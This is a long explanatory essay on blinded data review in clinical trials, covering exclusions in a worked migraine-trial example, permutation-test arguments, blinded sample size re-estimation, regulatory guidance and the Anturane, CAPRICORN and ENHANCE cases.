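| 1 | 014 | Last visit three days late | No rule applies; diary complete | In | In |
| 2 | 023 | Returned the first pack unopened and took no pills | Never took a pill | Out | Out |
| 3 | 037 | Three migraine days in the four weeks before randomisation; entry required four | Did not meet an entry criterion | Out | Out |
| 4 | 052 | Took 51 of 84 pills | Below 80% | In | Out |
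| 5 | 058 | Started a second preventive drug in week five | Other preventive drug | In | Out |
| 6 | 071 | Completed 11 of the last 28 diary days | Too few diary days | In | Out |
| 7 | 071 | Took 59 of 84 pills | Below 80%; already out | In | Out |
| 8 | 096 | Signed an outdated consent form | No rule applies; reported separately | In | In |
| 9 | 113 | Received a spare pack with the wrong number | Wrong pack | In | Out |
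| 10 | 128 | Took 67 of 84 pills | Below 80%, after a clarification | In | Out |
| 11 | 149 | Emergency doctor looked up the treatment in week seven | New rule | In | Out |
| 12 | 176 | Missed a blood test in week eight | No rule applies | In | In |

The 12 deviations concern 11 people. Two of these people leave both sets, six leave only the per-protocol set, and three stay in both. The full analysis set therefore contains 200 − 2 = 198 people, and the per-protocol set contains 198 − 6 = 192.

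A clinic noticed by chance that participant 037 was ineligible, and excluding only the people a clinic happens to notice could bias the comparison. E9 therefore allows such an exclusion only if the team measured the eligibility criterion before randomisation, can detect failures objectively, checks everyone equally, and excludes every failure it finds. The statistician runs the same check on all 200 diaries from before randomisation and finds no other failures.

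Participant 113's spare pack may have held the drug or the placebo. The team could ask the holder of the code, but that would reveal which treatment the pack held. The team excludes the participant from the per-protocol set whatever the pack contained. In the full set, it counts the participant in the arm the computer assigned.

Participant 128 took 79.8% of the pills, which rounds to 80%. The draft didn't mention rounding, so the team has to clarify it, and the minutes could read:

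> For item 10, the SAP excludes anyone who took "less than 80%" of the pills but does not mention rounding. The reviewers decided not to round, because rounding would admit people below the stated limit. Anyone who took 67 pills or fewer therefore leaves the per-protocol set. This decision changes only the SAP. Everyone present confirmed that they had not seen the allocation code or any results by arm.

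Nobody had foreseen participant 149's emergency, so the team adds a rule that anyone whose treatment became known before the end of week twelve is excluded from the per-protocol set. Knowing the treatment could affect how a participant fills in the diary. The rule covers all such cases, although there is only one.

ICH's good clinical practice guideline, E6(R3), requires sponsors to define the criteria for every analysis set in advance and to document the reason for each exclusion. A rule that the team adds at the review can still meet this requirement if it is in the signed SAP before unblinding.

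After unblinding, the statistician should check how the exclusions fall between the arms. If the pill does nothing, the six people excluded only from the per-protocol set would all come from the same arm in about 3% of trials. If all six do come from one arm, the per-protocol result is suspect, because the drug may have affected who followed the protocol. She should also repeat the main analysis with as many of the 200 participants as possible, to see whether leaving out participants 023 and 037 changed the result.

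### Who must stay out of the room

Many trials have a data monitoring committee, an independent group that examines results by arm during the trial and can recommend stopping it. Under E9, anyone involved in such an unblinded interim analysis, including whoever prepares the results, should take no part in the blinded review or in changes to the SAP.

Suppose a statistician prepared an interim report on the first 100 people in the migraine trial and noticed that the three participants who recorded a headache on each of the last 28 days were all on the drug. When the team reviews their diaries, she knows that dropping them would make the drug look better. Even if she means to be fair, she can't judge the question as if she didn't know this, and her colleagues may notice her reaction. She also knows roughly how the trial is going, because her report included half of the final data.

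Trial units don't always make this separation easy. Under Warwick Clinical Trials Unit's current procedure, *Blinding and Unblinding in Research Studies* (Wood, 2024), the study statistician who prepares the monitoring committee's report will normally need the full allocation code. The unit describes the duties as if one statistician wrote both the SAP and the confidential interim reports, though it notes that many trials have several. It also suggests a statistician from the monitoring committee as a possible independent reviewer of the SAP. Someone who has seen results by arm and then asks for changes to the plan would break E9's rule. To avoid this, the unit can give the interim reports to a second statistician and choose a reviewer from the trial's steering committee, which doesn't receive the unblinded reports.

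The final report must also distinguish decisions made at the blinded review from those made after the statistician had access to the treatment codes, because blinded decisions "will generally introduce less potential for bias", according to E9. The statement "we excluded eight participants" is true of the migraine trial's per-protocol set, but readers can't tell from it whether the team knew which treatment group the exclusions favored. Even blinded decisions need special care under E9 if side effects make the treatment easy to guess from the data, because the team may not be blinded in practice.

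### How teams keep the code hidden

ICH published the E6(R3) guideline on 6 January 2025, and the European Medicines Agency set 23 July 2025 as its effective date (Kim and Livornese, 2025, *The ICH E6(R3) Guideline*). The guideline treats blinding largely as a matter of data access. Sponsors must document who may see unblinded information and include the risk of unblinding in the trial's risk assessment. Staff who deal with the clinics should not have unblinded information unless the trial's design requires it. Computer systems must log new accounts, role changes and user access, and sponsors must withdraw permissions that people no longer need. These requirements are general, so sponsors have to work out the details.

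One common method is to split the statisticians and programmers into two teams. *Blinded & Coordinated* (Bajek and Georgijević, 2025) describes how this works at Fortrea, a company that runs trials for drug makers. The blinded team writes the analysis programs and tests them on dummy data. After database lock, the unblinded team runs the same programs on the real data in a restricted area. If a program fails, the unblinded team describes the fault without revealing any results, and the blinded team fixes it. The two teams' work areas have the same folder structure, which makes programs easy to transfer but creates a risk that someone gets access to the wrong area.

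A team can also rehearse the analysis on the real pooled data with dummy treatment codes. The statistician generates a random dummy allocation list, with the same clinics and block sizes as the real one, and produces every table in the report. The differences between the dummy arms mean nothing, but she can see whether a program drops participants or fails when a diary is empty. The list must be random because if she used the real list and renamed the arms A and B, the tables would show the true difference between them, and side effects might reveal which was which.

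Files other than the allocation list can also reveal treatments. ACRO and TransCelerate's *Safeguarding Blinding in Data Governance* (2025), a guide to E6(R3) by two industry groups, warns that reports from the system that assigns treatments and manages supplies may be emailed to the wrong people. Invoices and stock records can reveal a treatment too, so the guide recommends identifying products by code. If a drug reliably raises a liver enzyme, anyone who sees the enzyme values can guess who took it, and measurements of the drug in the blood are even more revealing. E9 suggests withholding such laboratory results from investigators and relevant sponsor staff. Data managers can keep them in a restricted file until unblinding, while someone outside the blinded team checks them for safety problems.

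Bajek and Georgijević give an example of a supposedly blinded file that could reveal who received which treatment. A laboratory sends a file of drug levels in the blood, but it is missing some participants whose samples the clinics recorded taking. Bajek and Georgijević don't explain the problem, but a likely explanation is that the laboratory tested only people on the drug, so the missing participants are the placebo arm.

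They suggest removing the file at once, deleting all backups, moving anyone who opened it to other work, and writing a formal plan to prevent a repeat. Deleting every copy seems unwise, because E6(R3) requires sponsors to document any unblinding and to assess how an unplanned one affected the results, which is hard to do without knowing what the file contained. The unblinded team could keep one copy in its restricted area. At Warwick, staff must report an accidental unblinding as a failure to comply with the protocol, and it may count as a serious breach.

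Under Wood's procedure, the planned unblinding happens after the data are locked and the SAP is approved. The statistician records this unblinding too, by completing a form stating when and why it happened and who carried it out, and makes sure it appears in the trial's unblinding log.

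## Why are decisions made on pooled data usually safe, and when do they fail?

The usual defence of blinded data review is that the reviewers cannot tell which arm a choice favours. Posch and Proschan (2012), in *Unplanned adaptations before breaking the blind*, showed mathematically that a permutation test keeps its 5% error rate whatever the team decides, even if the decision was unplanned, provided the treatment affected nothing the team inspected. One obvious side effect in the inspected data is enough to violate that condition.

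### Six patients and twenty assignments

A permutation test compares the observed difference between the arms with the differences that other assignments would have produced. Suppose the migraine trial has only six people, and the computer assigns three of them to the drug. At the end, the team has two outcomes for each person but doesn't know which arm each person was in.

| Participant | A | B | C | D | E | F |
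|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migraine days | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| Doses of painkiller | 6 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 12 | 9 |

There are 20 ways to choose three people out of six, and the computer was equally likely to pick any of them. If the pill does nothing, all six people would have had the same numbers under all 20 assignments. The assignment that makes the pill look best on migraine days is A, B and C, who had 2 + 4 + 5 = 11 days between them. Only one assignment in 20 gives a total that low, so its one-sided p-value is 1/20 = 0.05. The next best is A, B and D, with 14 days and a p-value of 2/20 = 0.10. For painkiller doses, the best assignment is A, B and D, with 13 doses and a p-value of 0.05.

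Suppose the team counts a p-value of 0.05 or less as significant. It studies the table without labels and chooses one outcome, for whatever reason. Only one of the 20 possible assignments gives a significant result for that outcome, and the computer had a 5% chance of picking that assignment. A team that had seen the labels could choose migraine days if the drug went to A, B and C, and painkillers if it went to A, B and D. Two of the 20 assignments would then give a significant result, doubling the false-positive rate to 10%.

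With 100 people in each arm, the number of possible assignments has 59 digits, so software draws a few thousand at random instead of listing them all. It must draw only assignments that the real randomisation could have produced. The migraine trial randomised people separately within each clinic, so the test must reshuffle the labels within each clinic. In an alignment experiment, the test may need to reshuffle the labels of whole training runs rather than single answers.

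### The general argument

Write X for everything the team inspected and Z for the assignment of participants to arms. Posch and Proschan's argument then has four steps.

1. The computer chose Z at random, so every permitted assignment was equally likely at the start.
2. If the treatment affects nothing in X, then X is independent of Z. Someone who has studied X still has no reason to think one assignment likelier than another.
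3. The team's decision depends only on X, so the assignments remain equally likely after the decision.
4. For whichever outcome and test the team chose, a permutation test therefore produces a false positive at most 5% of the time. Since this is true for each possible decision, it is also true on average.

Gelman and Loken objected that the specification φ depends on the data. When the team uses pooled data to make decisions, φ depends only on data that carry no information about the labels. Edwards proved a similar result in 1999 for a choice among models listed in advance. Posch and Proschan extended it to unforeseen changes, so the team doesn't need a list of possible decisions.

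Whether a decision is safe depends on the test's false-positive rate after that decision. Suppose a trial planned for 100 participants ends with 103 because three people had already agreed to join when it reached its target. This is safe because the test has a 5% false-positive rate with 103 participants too. But if the team adds people because the comparison between arms just missed significance, it gives a failed test another chance to succeed. Those trials would have produced no false positives if they had stopped as planned, but extending them produces some, so the overall rate rises.

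Posch and Proschan illustrate permissible changes with DASH, a trial of three diets for high blood pressure. Its investigators fixed their outcome in advance, but suppose they had planned to count the people whose blood pressure rose by at least 10 mmHg. If the pooled data contained so few such people that no way of dividing them among the diets could give a significant result, the investigators could lower the threshold to 5 mmHg and still have a valid permutation test. In the migraine trial, a team could change its definition of a response from 50% fewer migraine days to 30% fewer for the same reason.

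However, most trials plan a t-test, which compares two averages, rather than a permutation test. An unscrupulous statistician could use the pooled data to calculate how often the t-test would give a false positive across all permitted assignments, then keep the t-test if the rate was above 5% and switch to a permutation test if it was below. Posch and Proschan consider the resulting increase in false positives tiny in large trials, where the two tests nearly coincide.

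The t-test and the permutation test can give nearly the same p-value in small trials too. In *Randomization Tests in the Context of Trial Disruptions*, Proschan compares them on a trial that matched 22 communities in 11 pairs and offered a stop-smoking programme to one community in each pair. The p-values were 0.685 from the t-test and 0.686 from the permutation test. But when he turned one of the 11 differences into an extreme outlier, they became 0.17 and 0.30, respectively. A team that changes its analysis because of an outlier should therefore run the permutation test itself rather than assume the t-test will give a similar p-value.

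The permutation test protects the error rate but not the estimate of the drug's effect. If the drug works, the pooled data depend partly on that effect, and decisions based on them can push the estimate up or down. Posch and Proschan know of no way to correct for this when nobody wrote down which changes were possible and what would have triggered them. They recommend unplanned changes only when a trial cannot sensibly go on without them, and would never treat the results as equal to those of a design fixed from the start.

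### What pooled data usually reveal

The condition that the treatment affects nothing in X is false whenever the drug works and the team has looked at the main outcome. In most trials, the pooled outcome still says very little about the effect. Suppose the migraine team records a quality-of-life score that has a standard deviation *s* of 10 points within each arm, and the pill raises the average by *d* = 5 points. In the pooled data, half the people come from an arm whose average is *d*/2 above the overall average, and half from an arm whose average is *d*/2 below it. This adds (*d*/2)² to the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation:

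pooled variance = *s*² + *d*²/4 = 100 + 6.25 = 106.25

The pooled standard deviation is therefore 10.3 instead of 10. With 200 participants, it has a standard error of about 0.5, so the shift of 0.3 can't be distinguished from ordinary sampling variation. The difference in means between the arms has a standard error of 10 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 1.4 points. A difference of 5 points is about 3.5 standard errors, far above the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

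The team doesn't know *s* either. Even if it did, solving the formula for *d*² would give an estimate of about 25 with a standard error of about 42, which is compatible with no effect. And because the formula contains only the square of *d*, the team couldn't use it to tell whether the pill helped or harmed.

Real data show a similar result. In *Blinded sample size recalculation in randomized controlled trials with analysis of covariance*, Kanata, Hagiwara and Oba (2025) reanalysed two arms of an HIV trial with 1,054 participants. The combination treatment raised the count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, by 67 on average, which is more than seven standard errors. Yet the standard deviation was only slightly higher in the pooled data (147.9) than within the arms (144.0). This gap was much smaller than the difference between the two arms' own standard deviations (131 and 156), so nobody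 could have inferred the effect from the pooled standard deviation.

The next table repeats the calculation for larger effects, still with 100 people and a standard deviation of 10 in each arm. It assumes that each arm's scores follow a bell curve.

| True difference *d* | Pooled standard deviation | Shape of the pooled data | z for the comparison by arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | One peak | 0 |
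| 5 | 10.3 | One peak | 3.5 |
| 10 | 11.2 | One peak | 7.1 |
| 20 | 14.1 | One peak with a flat top | 14.1 |
| 40 | 22.4 | Two peaks | 28.3 |

The pooled scores show two peaks only when the difference between the arms exceeds twice the standard deviation within them. At *d* = 40, an effect few drugs reach, a statistician who split the scores halfway between the peaks would assign about 98% of the participants to the right arms.

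Proschan argues that even two peaks in the pooled data don't raise the false-positive rate. If the treatment caused them, it has an effect, so reporting one isn't a false positive. But doctors who can tell which arm a patient is in may care for the two groups differently during the rest of the trial, which distorts the estimate. Proschan's argument covers only the outcome with the peaks. If the team uses that outcome to work out which patients are in which arm, and then picks a favourable result from several other outcomes, it can produce false positives on those outcomes.

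### Leaks through outside knowledge

Someone who knows what result to expect in one arm can learn more from pooled data. Suppose that in earlier trials 30% of people on placebo needed emergency treatment for a migraine, and that the pooled rate in this trial is 20%. With arms of equal size, the pooled rate is the average of the two arms' rates. If the placebo rate is again about 30%, the rate on the drug must be about 10%, because (30% + 10%) / 2 = 20%.

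With 200 participants, this estimate has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points, so the true rate on the drug could be anywhere from almost zero to about 21%. The calculation also assumes that the placebo group in this trial resembles those in earlier ones. If the clinics recruited healthier people, whose rate on placebo is 20%, a drug with no effect would also produce a pooled rate of 20%.

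This leak doesn't make false positives more likely in a test of whether the drug has any effect. If the drug does nothing, the pooled rate would have been 20% however people were assigned, so nobody can use it to work out who took the drug. The leak can still damage the trial, because a sponsor who believes the drug prevents two thirds of emergencies may then recruit or treat people differently.

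### Side effects that identify the treated patients

Posch and Proschan give an extreme example of pooled data that reveal which arm each participant is in. An investigator in an AIDS trial examines three variables without treatment labels: deaths, serious AIDS events and the amount of the experimental drug in each participant's blood. The blood level shows who received the drug. The investigator can then compare deaths and AIDS events by arm and choose the more favourable one as the primary outcome.

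A side effect can do the same. Suppose the migraine pill does nothing for migraines but turns the urine of nearly everyone who takes it orange, and the review listing includes urine colour. A team that sorts participants by urine colour can see which of the five outcomes from the first section favours the drug most. If the team then tests that outcome, and the five are independent, its risk of a false positive rises to 23%, the same as if it had opened the code. The drug has no effect on the outcome the team tests, but it does affect urine colour, which the team inspected, so X and Z are no longer independent.

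The permutation test is still valid as a test of the broader claim that the treatment affected none of the inspected variables. If the result is significant, the team can conclude that the treatment affected at least one of them. In the AIDS example, everyone already knew that taking a drug puts it in the blood, so the team learns nothing from that conclusion. Posch and Proschan consider this a fair penalty for cheating, but it also applies to an honest team that looked at too much data.

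Less distinctive side effects reveal less about who received the drug. Suppose 30 of the 100 people on the drug feel sick, and 10 of the 100 on placebo. If the team compares people who felt sick with people who didn't on each of five independent outcomes, and picks the outcome with the most favourable difference, a one-sided 5% test on that outcome gives a false positive about 8% of the time. This is a much smaller increase than the one from orange urine.

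Replacing the individual entries with summaries only partly protects the blinding. The average drug level across both arms is harmless, because everyone could have guessed that about half the participants would have some drug in their blood. The correlations between drug level and each outcome are also summaries, but they show which outcome differs more between the arms. A team must therefore check whether each summary could contain information about the treatment effect.

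### How many variables can a team inspect?

If the team inspects only two outcomes, and neither has missing data, choosing between them can't raise the false-positive rate. If the drug affects neither outcome, the permutation argument applies. If it affects both, no false positive is possible. If it affects only migraine days, a false positive occurs only when the team chooses painkillers and gets a significant result, and the painkiller test is significant at most 5% of the time, however the team makes its choice.

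A third variable removes this guarantee because it can guide the choice between the other two. Missing data can act as that third variable. If the pill makes people drowsy and they forget their diaries, the gaps contain information about who is in which arm. Posch and Proschan still think it would be hard to fault a team for switching from an outcome with many gaps to one with almost none when those are the only two candidates. They would be more wary with a long list of outcomes, since the gaps in one could identify the arms and guide the choice among the rest. They also warn against enlarging a trial in response to poor adherence, since there is no reason to expect adherence to be the same in both arms.

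*Clinical trials impacted by the COVID-19 pandemic* (Kunz, Jörgens and colleagues, 2020) gives less strict advice. It recommends checking pooled data for people who stopped treatment, missing data and protocol violations, all of which a drug can affect. This is reasonable, because a team has to know how many visits the lockdowns disrupted before it can repair the trial. The risk depends on what the team then changes. Switching to a more robust method for missing data, while keeping the same outcome, gives the team much less room to steer towards a favourable result than choosing a new outcome does.

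The 12 deviations in the migraine trial are similar. Several involved unfinished packs of pills, and side effects are a common reason for those, so the team's decision not to round 79.8% up to 80% was not strictly independent of the treatment arms. But the statistician had removed migraine counts and side effects from the listing, so nobody could see whether leaving out participant 128 would make the drug look better.

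When a team needs to inspect more than two variables, *Salvaging type 1 error rate control by randomisation tests* (Posch, 2020) recommends a closed testing procedure, in which the team must also reject every joint hypothesis that includes the chosen outcome. For example, to claim an effect on migraine days, the team must reject both "no effect on migraine days" and "no effect on migraine days or painkillers". The Bonferroni correction is a simple version. If it covers every candidate outcome listed in the plan, it keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5% even if the team worked out every treatment label, but it lowers the chance of detecting a real effect.

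Knowing how many patients are in each arm can also bias a decision made on pooled data. Posch and Proschan imagine a trial with three patients per arm, in which the team sees the outcomes of the first three patients and knows that all three were on the control treatment. If all three had a bad outcome, the team can keep to the plan, because three good outcomes on the drug would give a one-sided p-value of 1/20. If only one had a bad outcome, the planned trial can no longer reach significance, and the team can enlarge it. Choosing the sample size this way raises the error rate, even though nobody saw a comparison between the arms. To prevent this, the permutation test should reshuffle labels separately among the patients who joined before the decision and those who joined after it.

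### Changing the number of participants

Teams most often use pooled outcome data during a trial to correct its size. The number of participants a trial needs depends on the standard deviation of the outcome, which the team has to guess in advance. For two equal arms, the usual formula for the total is

N = 4(z₁ + z₂)² × *s*² / *d*²

where *d* is the difference that the trial should be able to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting that difference, z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0.84. If *s* is 10 and *d* is 5, the trial needs 126 people.

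Suppose the pooled standard deviation turns out to be 13 halfway through the trial. Under a method Kieser and Friede published in 2003, the team puts the pooled variance, 169, straight into the formula and gets 214 people. In 1992, Gould and Shih had combined the pooled variance with the effect assumed in the plan. One way to do this is to subtract *d*²/4 from the pooled variance, which leaves 162.75 and gives 206 people. The two answers are close because the treatment effect adds little to the pooled variance. Neither calculation uses the observed difference between the arms.

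FDA's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019) describes a trial of eliprodil, a drug for severe head injury. The trial sorted patients into three categories of recovery, and nobody could predict how many people on placebo would fall into each. The team had planned to update its estimates from pooled data, and it raised the number of patients from 400 to 450. Kanata and colleagues apply the same idea to trials that adjust for covariates. This adjustment can reduce the number of people needed. In repeated analyses of a sample from the HIV trial, the requirement fell from 146 people to 100 with one set of covariates and rose to 158 with another.

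After a blinded change to the sample size, most teams run an ordinary t-test as if the size had been fixed from the start. Kieser and Friede tested this practice only by simulation, using an approximation that could have hidden a small excess of false positives. *Some Notes on Blinded Sample Size Re-Estimation* (Glimm and Läuter, 2013) reports that many statisticians in drug companies nevertheless believed someone had proved it safe.

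Glimm and Läuter simulated ten million tiny studies with no effect. Each study began with two observations and added two more if the first two varied enough. A t-test set at 5% gave false positives in 5.42% of the studies. The excess came entirely from the studies that continued, which had a rate of 5.5%, since the rate was exactly 5% in those that stopped after two observations. When studies began with five observations and added another five, the overall rate was 5.08%. Glimm and Läuter conclude that the method is safe in practice for trials that test whether one treatment is better than another. A team with a very small trial can keep the rate at 5% by using a permutation test that reshuffles the labels separately for data collected before and after the design change.

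Decisions made on pooled data are riskier in non-inferiority trials. These trials test whether a new treatment is worse than an old one by less than a set margin, so the null hypothesis is that it is worse by at least that margin. If the null hypothesis is true, the arms differ and the pooled data are not independent of the treatment labels.

Suppose the non-inferiority margin is 5 points and the new drug is exactly 5 points worse, so a claim of non-inferiority would be false. If chance makes the observed gap only 2 points, the pooled variance is slightly smaller and the formula adds fewer participants, so the final gap is more likely to stay small. If chance makes the gap 8 points, the pooled variance is larger and the formula adds more participants, who tend to bring the gap back towards 5. Both adjustments favour the new drug, even though nobody has seen the treatment labels.

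Glimm and Läuter therefore reject blinded sample size re-estimation for confirmatory non-inferiority trials, while the FDA expects it to inflate the false-positive rate only slightly and asks sponsors to calculate by how much. Since the inflation depends on the non-inferiority margin and the rule for adding participants, simulating the planned trial seems more useful than a general ban. If the simulated false-positive rate is too high, the team can choose another test before the trial starts.

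### Choosing between a composite outcome and its main part

A composite endpoint counts a participant as having an event if any of several things happens. More people have events, so the trial may need fewer participants, but the result is harder to interpret. *Adaptive clinical trial designs with blinded selection of binary composite endpoints* (Bofill Roig, Gómez Melis and colleagues, 2022) proposes a rule that uses pooled data to choose between a composite and its most important component.

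One example is a trial in peritoneal dialysis, which filters the blood through the lining of the abdomen. The most important component of the outcome is infection or deterioration of that lining, and the other is technical failure of the dialysis. If both usually happen to the same people, including technical failure adds few new cases and may only dilute the effect. Whether to include it therefore depends on the correlation between the two, which earlier studies rarely report.

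The team first fixes the effect it expects on each component. It uses these effects and the pooled event rates to calculate what the rates in each arm would be, then estimates the correlation from those rates. It then calculates how many participants each endpoint would need and picks the one that needs fewer. In the dialysis example, the team would typically choose the composite when the estimated correlation is below 0.2, and the main component otherwise.

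Bofill Roig and colleagues tested the rule in 1,166 scenarios with 100,000 simulated trials each. When the treatment had no effect, the false positive rate stayed at 5%. When the treatment worked as expected and the team chose the endpoint after the trial finished, the chance of detecting the effect was never below 80%, but it sometimes fell to 60% if the team always used the composite. When the team estimated event rates and correlation from unblinded data, the ordinary test produced too many false positives, even though the rule still used expected rather than observed effects.

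The simulations measured false positives only for treatments that affected neither component. Posch and Proschan's result for two outcomes suggests that the choice is also safe when the treatment affects just one component, provided that no data are missing. But the rule is less useful in that case. In the simulations, it did better than one fixed endpoint and worse than the other.

### What regulators accept

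The FDA's 2019 guidance avoids the terms "blinded" and "unblinded" analysis because they confuse what people know with what the analysis uses. It calls an analysis non-comparative if it makes no use of the treatment assignments. An open-label trial, in which everyone knows who receives which treatment, can therefore include a non-comparative analysis, though it is harder to show that knowledge of the assignments didn't influence the decision. A table that compares "arm A" with "arm B" is comparative even if nobody knows which one is the drug.

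According to the FDA, adaptations based on non-comparative data generally have "no effect or a limited effect" on the Type I error rate, if the team specified them adequately in advance. The FDA expects the plan to include the exact rule for changing the sample size. A monitoring committee that has seen results by arm may take part in the decision, and a fixed rule gives it less room to act on that knowledge.

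ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) says a team should use blinded data to resize a trial when it guessed the standard deviation or the placebo event rate wrongly. The team should follow a rule in the protocol that sets a minimum and maximum size. An ordinary analysis may then be acceptable for a reasonably large trial that tests whether one of two treatments is better on a continuous outcome. Non-inferiority trials may need another method. Resizing a trial according to the observed treatment effect is much more dangerous, and ICH warns that it can more than double the Type I error rate if the analysis doesn't account for it.

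E20 was apparently still a draft in early October 2026. ICH released it for consultation in June 2025, noting that it does not replace existing regional guidance. *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, the Swiss regulator Swissmedic's account of the June 2026 assembly, lists only one final guideline, an annex to E6(R3). The next assembly is due on 17 and 18 November.

The E20 draft and the FDA's guidance give little help with an unplanned change at a blinded review. The draft excludes unplanned changes, and the FDA advises sponsors to discuss any design change with it as soon as possible when something completely unforeseen happens. A team in that position has to rely on E9's provisions for the blinded review and on Posch and Proschan's argument, and it needs to convince readers that the treatment could not have affected the data the team inspected. The minutes of the review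 should therefore list every variable the reviewers saw, including any they did not use.

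## What happened when trials changed their analysis before or after unblinding?

A team that changes its analysis after seeing only pooled data still has to convince outsiders that it saw nothing else. The consequences of such disputes and changes differed in four well-known trials. The FDA turned down one drug after investigators had excluded patients and classified deaths in ways that favoured it. In another trial, a committee changed the endpoint and lost a result that would have been statistically significant without the change. Two companies dropped a change they had made while blinded after critics accused them of manipulating the data. A US government agency changed its trial's endpoint early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and the FDA accepted the result.

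### Anturane: which patients and which deaths count?

Researchers in the Anturane Reinfarction Trial gave either sulfinpyrazone (sold as Anturane) or a placebo to 1,629 people who had recently had a heart attack. In 1980 they reported that the drug had reduced sudden deaths by about 74% in the first six months. To get this figure, they had to decide which patients to include in the analysis and which deaths to count as sudden.

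They left out 71 patients who, on inspection, had not met the entry criteria.

| | Deaths on Anturane | Deaths on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone randomised | 74 of 813 (9.1%) | 89 of 816 (10.9%) |
| Excluded as ineligible | 10 of 38 (26.3%) | 4 of 33 (12.1%) |
| Everyone else | 64 of 775 (8.3%) | 85 of 783 (10.9%) |

A simple comparison of all randomised patients gives a p-value of about 0.22, which falls to about 0.08 without the 71 excluded patients. The exclusions may have been honest. If each of the 14 deaths among the excluded patients was equally likely to fall in either arm, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would occur about 18% of the time. But a fifth of the excluded patients had died, compared with a tenth of the others. Either the ineligible patients were sicker, or someone had checked the records of patients who died more closely. Checking everyone equally, as E9 later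 required and as the migraine team did for participant 037, rules out the second explanation.

The investigators also excluded deaths in the first seven days of treatment and deaths more than seven days after a patient stopped taking the pills. The second exclusion can hide harm if a drug makes people so ill that they stop taking it and die two weeks later.

Robert Temple and Gordon Pledger of the FDA published the agency's objections in *The FDA's Critique of the Anturane Reinfarction Trial* (1980). They found that the investigators had applied their own definition of sudden death inconsistently, and that the errors mostly favoured the drug. The six-month result depended on few deaths, so reclassifying even a handful could change it. Counting all deaths among all randomised patients would have avoided the need to classify them, but the drug had no significant effect on that measure. The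 FDA did not approve Anturane for preventing sudden death.

### CAPRICORN: a change that cost the sponsor a significant result

The CAPRICORN trial compared carvedilol, a beta blocker that slows the heart and lowers blood pressure, with a placebo in 1,959 people whose hearts pumped weakly after a heart attack. The planned primary endpoint was death from any cause. According to Wiki Journal Club, the organisers later worried that the trial might be too small to show an effect on deaths alone.

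The steering committee therefore divided the 0.05 significance level between two primary endpoints. *CAPRICORN*, a journal article on the episode, reports that the committee assigned 0.045 to a combined endpoint of death or hospital admission for cardiovascular disease, and 0.005 to death alone.

In the placebo group, 15.3% of patients died, compared with 11.9% in the carvedilol group (p = 0.031). This result would have been a success under the original plan, but it missed the new plan's threshold by a wide margin. The combined endpoint also failed (p = 0.296). Many patients had been admitted to hospital with non-specific chest pain, and counting those admissions diluted the effect on deaths.

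With the same number of deaths, carvedilol would have had to lower the death rate by about 30%, rather than the observed 23%, to reach significance at the 0.005 level. How the committee divided the 5% significance level mattered as much as the new endpoint. If it had assigned 0.01 to the combined endpoint and 0.04 to death alone, the reduction in deaths would have been statistically significant.

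A sponsor has to meet the new threshold even when the old endpoint did well. If it could return to the old endpoint whenever the new one failed, it would have two chances of a false positive, so its overall false-positive risk would exceed 5%.

A steering committee normally sees only pooled data, and a low number of deaths there is enough to raise doubts about whether the trial is large enough. The result also makes it unlikely that the committee was trying to help the drug, because a committee that knew carvedilol was ahead on deaths would hardly have reserved only a tenth of the significance level for them. This is evidence of blinding but not proof, since the lead might have appeared only after the change.

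*CAPRICORN* predicted that carvedilol would probably not get a licence for this use in Europe or the United States, but the FDA approved it in March 2003 for reducing cardiovascular deaths in such patients. Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *GSK Coreg adds mortality claim* reports that the agency's advisers had considered other carvedilol studies and experience with other beta blockers. It gives the missed threshold as 0.004, not 0.005, and notes that the new label cited the 23% reduction without mentioning a missed threshold. The approval seems reasonable, because a regulator can weigh all the evidence on a drug, while the significance level applies to a single trial. But a doctor who read only the label would not have known that the trial had failed on both primary endpoints.

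### ENHANCE: a blinded change that critics didn't believe

Merck and Schering-Plough sold Vytorin, a pill that combined the cholesterol-lowering drug ezetimibe with an older drug, simvastatin. The ENHANCE trial compared the combination with simvastatin alone in 720 people with inherited very high cholesterol. Researchers used ultrasound to measure the walls of the carotid arteries in the neck, which thicken as the arteries become diseased. The planned primary endpoint was the change in average thickness across six sites.

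The trial ended in April 2006, but the companies still hadn't published results in November 2007. They then announced that they had convened an independent panel because some of the measurements varied oddly, BioCentury reported. Davidson explains in the *Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine* that some parts of the carotid arteries are hard to see on ultrasound, and that the team had discarded 17% of the measurements from those parts. The panel reviewed blinded data and suggested using only the common carotid arteries, which are the easiest to measure. Measurements there had succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 88% for all six sites, and recent trials suggested that they also predicted patients' health better.

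This looks like a defensible use of blinded review, because the reasons for the change concerned measurement quality and some of them came from outside the trial. One objection is that the drug might have affected which scans were readable. A stronger objection is that the original plan could have included a rule for unreadable scans, since the difficulty of measuring these sites was predictable.

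Critics were more concerned about who controlled the data. Health Care Renewal (2007), a blog that often criticised the drug industry, complained that the companies owned and analysed the data while the trial's principal investigator had no access to the original data. Pink Sheet, a trade publication, reported that the investigator was not on the panel and was absent when it made its recommendation. The blog's later post, *Manipulation of ENHANCE Reversed* (2007), cites a *Wall Street Journal* report in which he regretted not standing up to the companies when they told him of their decision.

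On 11 December 2007, the companies announced they would keep the original endpoint after all. On the same day, a committee of the US House of Representatives wrote to both chief executives asking about the delay and the change. A company spokesman called the timing an "ironic coincidence", according to Pink Sheet's *Vytorin trial receives House scrutiny*. Schering-Plough stated on its website that "neither the companies nor the investigators know the results of the trial". A week later, FDAnews' *Merck/Schering-Plough Backpedals on Vytorin Trial Endpoint* (2007) said the reversal had done little to end the suspicion.

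The companies released the main result in January 2008. Peck (2008), in *ENHANCE Finds No Slowing of Plaque Burden With Ezetimibe/Simvastatin (Vytorin)*, reported that the artery walls had thickened by 0.0111 mm on the combination and by 0.0058 mm on simvastatin alone, with a p-value of 0.29. The difference was tiny and favored simvastatin alone. In the full report that spring, the investigators also found no significant difference in their other artery measurements, so the proposed change would not have shown a benefit from the combination.

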